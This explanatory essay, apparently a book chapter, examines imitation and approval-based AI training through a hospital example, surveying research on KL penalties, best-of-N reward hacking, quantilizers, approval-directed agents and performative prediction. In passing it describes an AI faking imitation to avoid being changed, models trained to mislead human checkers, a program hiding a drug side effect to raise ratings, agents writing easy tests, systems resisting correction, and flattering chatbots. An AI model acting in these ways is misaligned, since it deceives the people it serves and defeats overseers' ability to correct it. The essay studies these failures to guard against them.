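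Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a program with its own aims might imitate people perfectly during training, to avoid being changed, and pursue its aims later. Such a program would need one part to predict what people do, and the part with the aims would only pass those predictions on. They argue that this second part wouldn't make the imitation more accurate, so training would tend to degrade it or put it to better use.

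A program that imitates a person well on average can still make rare mistakes. When training penalises the program for giving a low probability to what the person did, giving a probability of 0.001 to something the person would never do raises the penalty by only about 0.001. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the program then has a 63% chance of making such a mistake at least once. Even one could kill a patient if the program makes medical decisions, though most would probably be isolated slips, because nothing in the training would make them add up to a plan.

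In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) are less reassuring about systems that first learn to imitate people and then learn to earn rewards. They write that developers train all leading language models this way, with a KL penalty for departing too far from the imitator. The penalty is meant to keep the system from doing things that the people it imitates wouldn't do.

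If the penalty compared the system with the person's real behaviour, it would be infinite for anything she would never do. But an imitator that isn't certain what she would do has to give such actions some probability. If it gives one of them a probability of 1%, the penalty for taking that action with certainty is ln(100), or about 4.6, which a large enough reward will outweigh. Cohen and colleagues show that when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system.

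Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that the system avoids any action the person might not take. This proposal is still theoretical, and a strict version could prevent the system from acting when the person might reasonably do several things. If the doctor might treat either X or Y, the system could not choose either, and the hospital would have to ask her.

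## What happens when predicted approval is optimised or shapes opinion

Instead of copying the doctor, the hospital could have a program write 100 treatment plans for a patient, use a learned judge to predict how the doctor would rate each one, and carry out the plan with the highest predicted rating. The program would no longer be limited to actions it can perform exactly as a person does, as the block-stacking robot was. But the patient's treatment would then depend heavily on the learned judge's largest mistakes. If doctors see the predictions, their opinions may change, and so may the ratings the system learns from next.

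### The highest score and the largest error

Suppose 80% of the plans that the program writes are ordinary and worth 5 out of 10, 19% are good and worth 8, and 1% are worth 0 because they include a false statement that the program checked for dangerous drug interactions. The learned judge scores the first two groups correctly but gives the last group 10. On randomly chosen plans, its scores are too high by an average of only 0.1, so it would do very well in an ordinary test.

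A flawed plan always wins if there is one. When the program writes *N* plans, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99*ᴺ*.

| Plans written | Chance that a flawed plan wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.1 |

The winning score keeps rising as more plans are compared, but the winner's true value peaks at ten plans. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this peak the hacking threshold and compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The curse can arise even with an unbiased judge. If ten plans are all worth 5 and each score is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6, the winning score is 6 in all but one case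 in 1,024.

In that second example the winner is overrated but no worse than the other plans. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that whether a longer search does harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of a plan's quality, searching through more plans keeps improving the result, because very large errors are so rare that a plan with an extreme score is probably also a good one. If very large errors are more common, extreme scores become almost unrelated to quality as the search grows, and the winner is on average no better than a random plan. The result can be worse than random if the learned judge makes its largest errors on bad plans, as it does with the missing drug checks.

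### Measurements of overoptimised judges

Gao and colleagues documented this pattern in language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters, and the scores it gave another model first rose and then fell as that model moved further from its original behaviour. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes another result from 2023. When a quarter of the labels were noisy, roughly the level of disagreement in real preference data, performance fell once the system chose from more than 16 answers.

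Newer measurements suggest that the problem is real but affects some judges and tasks more than others. Gui and colleagues used published data containing 32 answers from each of four language models to every question, with correct answers identified. They had 13 learned judges pick the highest-scoring answer in each of five kinds of task, giving 65 combinations of judge and task. In six combinations, all involving programming, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. One judge did best when it chose between two answers, and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy when it chose from 32. For three others, a random answer was better than the top-scoring one, and choosing from 32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other combinations might still fail when there are more answers to choose from, because a rare error has little effect until there are enough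 answers for it to appear.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained learned judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had each pick from up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. A much larger model supplied the comparisons and measured the results. The best improvement a learned judge could achieve grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels.

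Aouad and colleagues conclude that a designer with more comparisons can safely let a system move further from its original behaviour, but the safe distance grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiment used a model in place of people throughout, so it measures how a search exploits errors in predicting approval and leaves out cases where people approve of the wrong thing.

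Training a system to earn high scores can have the same effect as searching for them. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learned from rewards for meeting the criteria in a rubric. On health questions unlike those in its training, its true score rose with the rubric score until about step 240, peaked at 31.2%, and then fell while the rubric score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

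Sometimes the learned judge correctly predicts people's approval, but the people are mistaken, as when the pharmacist gave a 9 to a draft that reported a check nobody had made. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking people to check models' answers within a time limit. People accepted wrong answers more often when the models had been trained with RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. The training had made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. A more accurate learned judge would make this worse, because it would better predict which false claims people will believe.

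### Searching less hard

The simplest remedy is to stop the search early. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find the number of answers beyond which more choice reduced accuracy, set a cap there, and tested the cap on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations the gain was 0.9 points, because most of them needed no cap. A designer needs known correct answers to set the cap, and the hospital has none for the choice between X and Y.

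Another remedy is to choose an option at random, with higher-scoring options more likely, instead of always taking the top one. In soft best-of-*N*, option *i* with score *sᵢ* has a probability proportional to exp(λ*sᵢ*), where λ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose one of the hospital's 100 plans is flawed, 19 are good and 80 are ordinary. Taking the top plan always yields a value of 0. With λ at 0.5, the program picks the flawed plan about 7% of the time, and the average value is 6.1.

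The gain depends on choosing λ well. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robot controllers that chose from 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making a system optimise less strongly in everything it does would significantly reduce performance, because it would also restrict the planning that people want from the system.

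### Approving of acts instead of results

In the 2010s, Christiano proposed a different kind of limit. An approval-directed agent chooses each act by predicting how highly its overseer would rate that act if she considered it carefully. It does not pursue a separate goal through a series of acts.

Suppose the hospital's program can hide a side effect from the doctor. If it maximises the rating she will give after the treatment, it may hide the side effect to raise that rating from 6 to 9. An approval-directed program would instead predict how she would now rate a plan that includes deceiving her. That rating might be 1, so the program would tell her about the side effect. The same reasoning applies to pressuring her or changing her values, as long as she would disapprove beforehand.

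Christiano also argued that mistakes would be easier to correct. A system that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected system would stop pursuing that goal. An approval-directed agent has no such reason if its overseer would disapprove of resistance. The overseer also doesn't have to write down everything she values before the system can start work.

The first difficulty is that no doctor can inspect every act a program considers, so a learned judge must predict her approval. Choosing the act with the highest predicted approval will again favour acts that the judge overrates. If the judge doesn't detect that a plan lacks a drug check, predicting the doctor's present opinion instead of her later one won't help.

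The overseer's knowledge also limits the system. If the program devises a drug whose chemistry she doesn't understand, her immediate opinion of it is nearly worthless. Christiano hoped to solve this by having other AI systems help overseers, and by training each new system to reproduce the judgement of an overseer with that help. Sceptics doubt that this would produce very capable systems, but some still see merit in using approval to guide action.

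Human pride is an encouraging precedent. A student who wants an admired teacher to think her honest may refuse to win that opinion with a clever lie, even one certain to work, because she imagines the teacher would be appalled by it. She judges the plan by the teacher's imagined approval before she acts, so a capable mind can evidently work this way. But people do sometimes deceive those they admire, and nobody has shown how to build this motive into a machine reliably. The student may also be wrong about what the teacher would approve of, and she may never find out.

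Training by approval has already worked on a small scale. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that short-sighted training with approval feedback can prevent language-model agents from learning some multi-step tricks. In one of their examples, an agent writes tests and then code to pass them. Rewarding the agent for later success encourages it to write easy tests. Basing the reward for the tests on an overseer's approval of them removes that incentive, though the overseer must still be able to recognise a poor test.

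### Choosing from the best of what people do

A quantilizer limits its search by choosing at random from the better actions a person might take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a person and a system that maximises a score.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person would take action *a*. The quantilizer ranks the actions by predicted approval and keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by how likely the person is to take them. It then draws from the actions it has kept in the same proportions as before. Since their probabilities add up to *q*, it divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action at the cut-off may be only partly inside the top fraction. For every action, the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) therefore satisfies

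*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the person.

If *q* is 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the person's. The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictions of approval are, so the bound holds even if the learned judge gives its highest scores to the most harmful actions.

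The hospital's flawed plans are a worst case of this kind. Suppose a doctor would produce flawed, good and ordinary plans in the same proportions as the program did.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the doctor) | 1% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer does much better than the doctor when *q* is 0.2, but at 0.01 it keeps only the flawed plans. Someone who doesn't know how common the flaws are can't tell from the scores which value of *q* is best.

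The limit also restricts how much good the system can do. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a diagnosis worth 100, and the learned judge scores every plan correctly. A search through enough plans would almost always find it. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would choose it only 1% of the time, because the limit applies to excellent actions as well as harmful ones.

The choice of *D* matters as much as the choice of *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. If the hospital uses an imitator's predictions as *D*, the bound limits harm relative to the imitator, which may give some probability to actions the doctor would never take. If ordinary doctors sometimes make disastrous choices, a small *q* could make those choices common.

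Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. Suppose a patient dies only if the system makes the same rare error three times in a row. A doctor who makes the error 1% of the time, independently each time, would kill one patient in a million. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with *q* at 0.1 could make the error 10% of the time, and so kill one patient in 1,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Treating all three decisions as one plan would again limit the risk to ten times the doctor's, but the system would then have to predict and rank whole courses of treatment.

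Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee depends on the direction of the learned judge's errors. Quantilizing offers the best guarantee of any strategy if the score may omit harms, but the guarantee can fail if the score may also omit large benefits. For example, the doctor's plans might be acceptable on average because some do great good that the score omits, while the plans in the top tenth do only harm. When the score may omit both, Carey shows that copying the person has the best guarantee.

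He also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games in which the score only partly matched the real aim. In the pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximised the score exploited it in all three games and did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers always did better than these systems, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one game, where the strictest quantilizer kept the top 1% of human play. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One reason may be that keeping a smaller fraction of human play leaves fewer examples to learn from.

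### Predictions that change their own answers

So far the doctor's opinions have stayed fixed while a system exploited them. Suppose the hospital now shows its doctors the percentage of them that the system expects to choose X. This figure will influence some doctors, and the system will later learn from their choices. Talat and colleagues' point that a predicted verdict works as a verdict then applies, even though the doctors still make every decision.

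Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the thing it predicts. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once a model with settings θ is in use (this *D* is unrelated to the quantilizer's). If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on a case *z*, a model with settings θ* is performatively stable when

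θ* minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ*).

A stable model is the best possible predictor of the behaviour it has helped produce, so retraining on new data leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions and the error function meets certain conditions.

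Suppose that 20 of 100 doctors always choose patient X, 10 always choose patient Y, and 70 choose whichever patient the system predicts the majority will favour. If the system first predicts 70% for X, as in the original vote, 90 doctors choose X. After retraining, it predicts 90%, and 90 doctors choose X again. If it first predicts 30% for X, only 20 doctors choose X, and after retraining it correctly predicts 20% from then on. The 90% and 20% predictions are both stable and perfectly accurate, but a different patient gets the treatment in each case. Who gets it depends on the system's first prediction, regardless of which patient has the stronger claim.

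Selecting for accuracy can favour one result over another without good reason. A system that predicts each doctor's choice can be right 90% of the time if 90 of 100 doctors choose X, but only 80% of the time if 80 choose Y. A designer who selected the more accurate system would favour X because doctors who agree are easier to predict.

### How AI systems amplify people's biases

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a model can pick up a small human bias, enlarge it and pass it on to other people. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

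In one experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then judged new faces, saw the classifier's label after each judgement, and could change their answer. Their initial answers, given before they saw the label for that group, gradually shifted towards "more sad", from 49.9% before they saw any of the classifier's labels to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

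When people took the classifier's place, the bias didn't grow. People who had learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and seeing those answers had no clear effect on another group. Part of the difference was due to people trusting the AI more. They changed their answer in 33% of cases where the AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% of cases where another person did. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, the bias still grew, though only to 55.3%.

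Glickman and Sharot traced the classifier's extra bias to noise in its training data. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it learned the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that 3-point bias, it chose "more sad" every time. Nothing in the faces predicted the random labels, so always giving the more common answer was the most accurate strategy. Similarly, a model trained on the choices of judges who waver between X and Y could always predict X, even if the judges favour X only slightly.

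In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One program overestimated this by about 25 points on average. While working with it, people overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 before. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about the same size.

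The researchers also showed 100 people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

These results concern perception and beliefs about who does a job. None of the three tasks asked what anyone ought to do, and people may hold moral convictions more firmly than impressions of faces they saw for half a second. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effects last.

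### Advice about right and wrong

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) provides some direct evidence about moral judgement. The researchers gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, after each had read advice written by ChatGPT either for or against the sacrifice. People tended to judge in line with the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. ChatGPT had given both kinds of advice when the researchers asked about the issue in different ways, so its influence didn't depend on a consistent moral view.

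That study used a 2023 chatbot and an artificial dilemma. More recent research concerns advice about people's own conflicts. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers are common across leading AI models. Such answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They also increase people's trust in the system and preference for it.

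A system optimised for predicted approval could change the opinions it later learns from. If a nurse asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a colleague and it tells her that she did nothing wrong, she may rate the answer highly. A learned judge trained on such ratings would give flattering answers high scores, and a system that maximised those scores would flatter more. People who had received this advice would then supply the next round of ratings, perhaps with less sense of what they owed to others. The *Science* study is evidence that flattery affects people in this way and that they prefer it, but nobody has yet shown the whole cycle making moral judgements worse over repeated rounds of training.

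People already influence one another's moral judgements, as Chen and colleagues found when they showed people how a forum's members had split. Treiman and colleagues found in experiments that even supplying training data can change how people act later. But a widely used system can give millions of people the same advice, so their later agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

The hospital could hide the system's predictions from some doctors and regularly compare their verdicts with everyone else's. If the two groups began to differ, the system would probably be changing opinion. The hospital would still have to find out why, because doctors who see the predictions might have learned something useful about the patients, or they might just have stopped thinking about Y.
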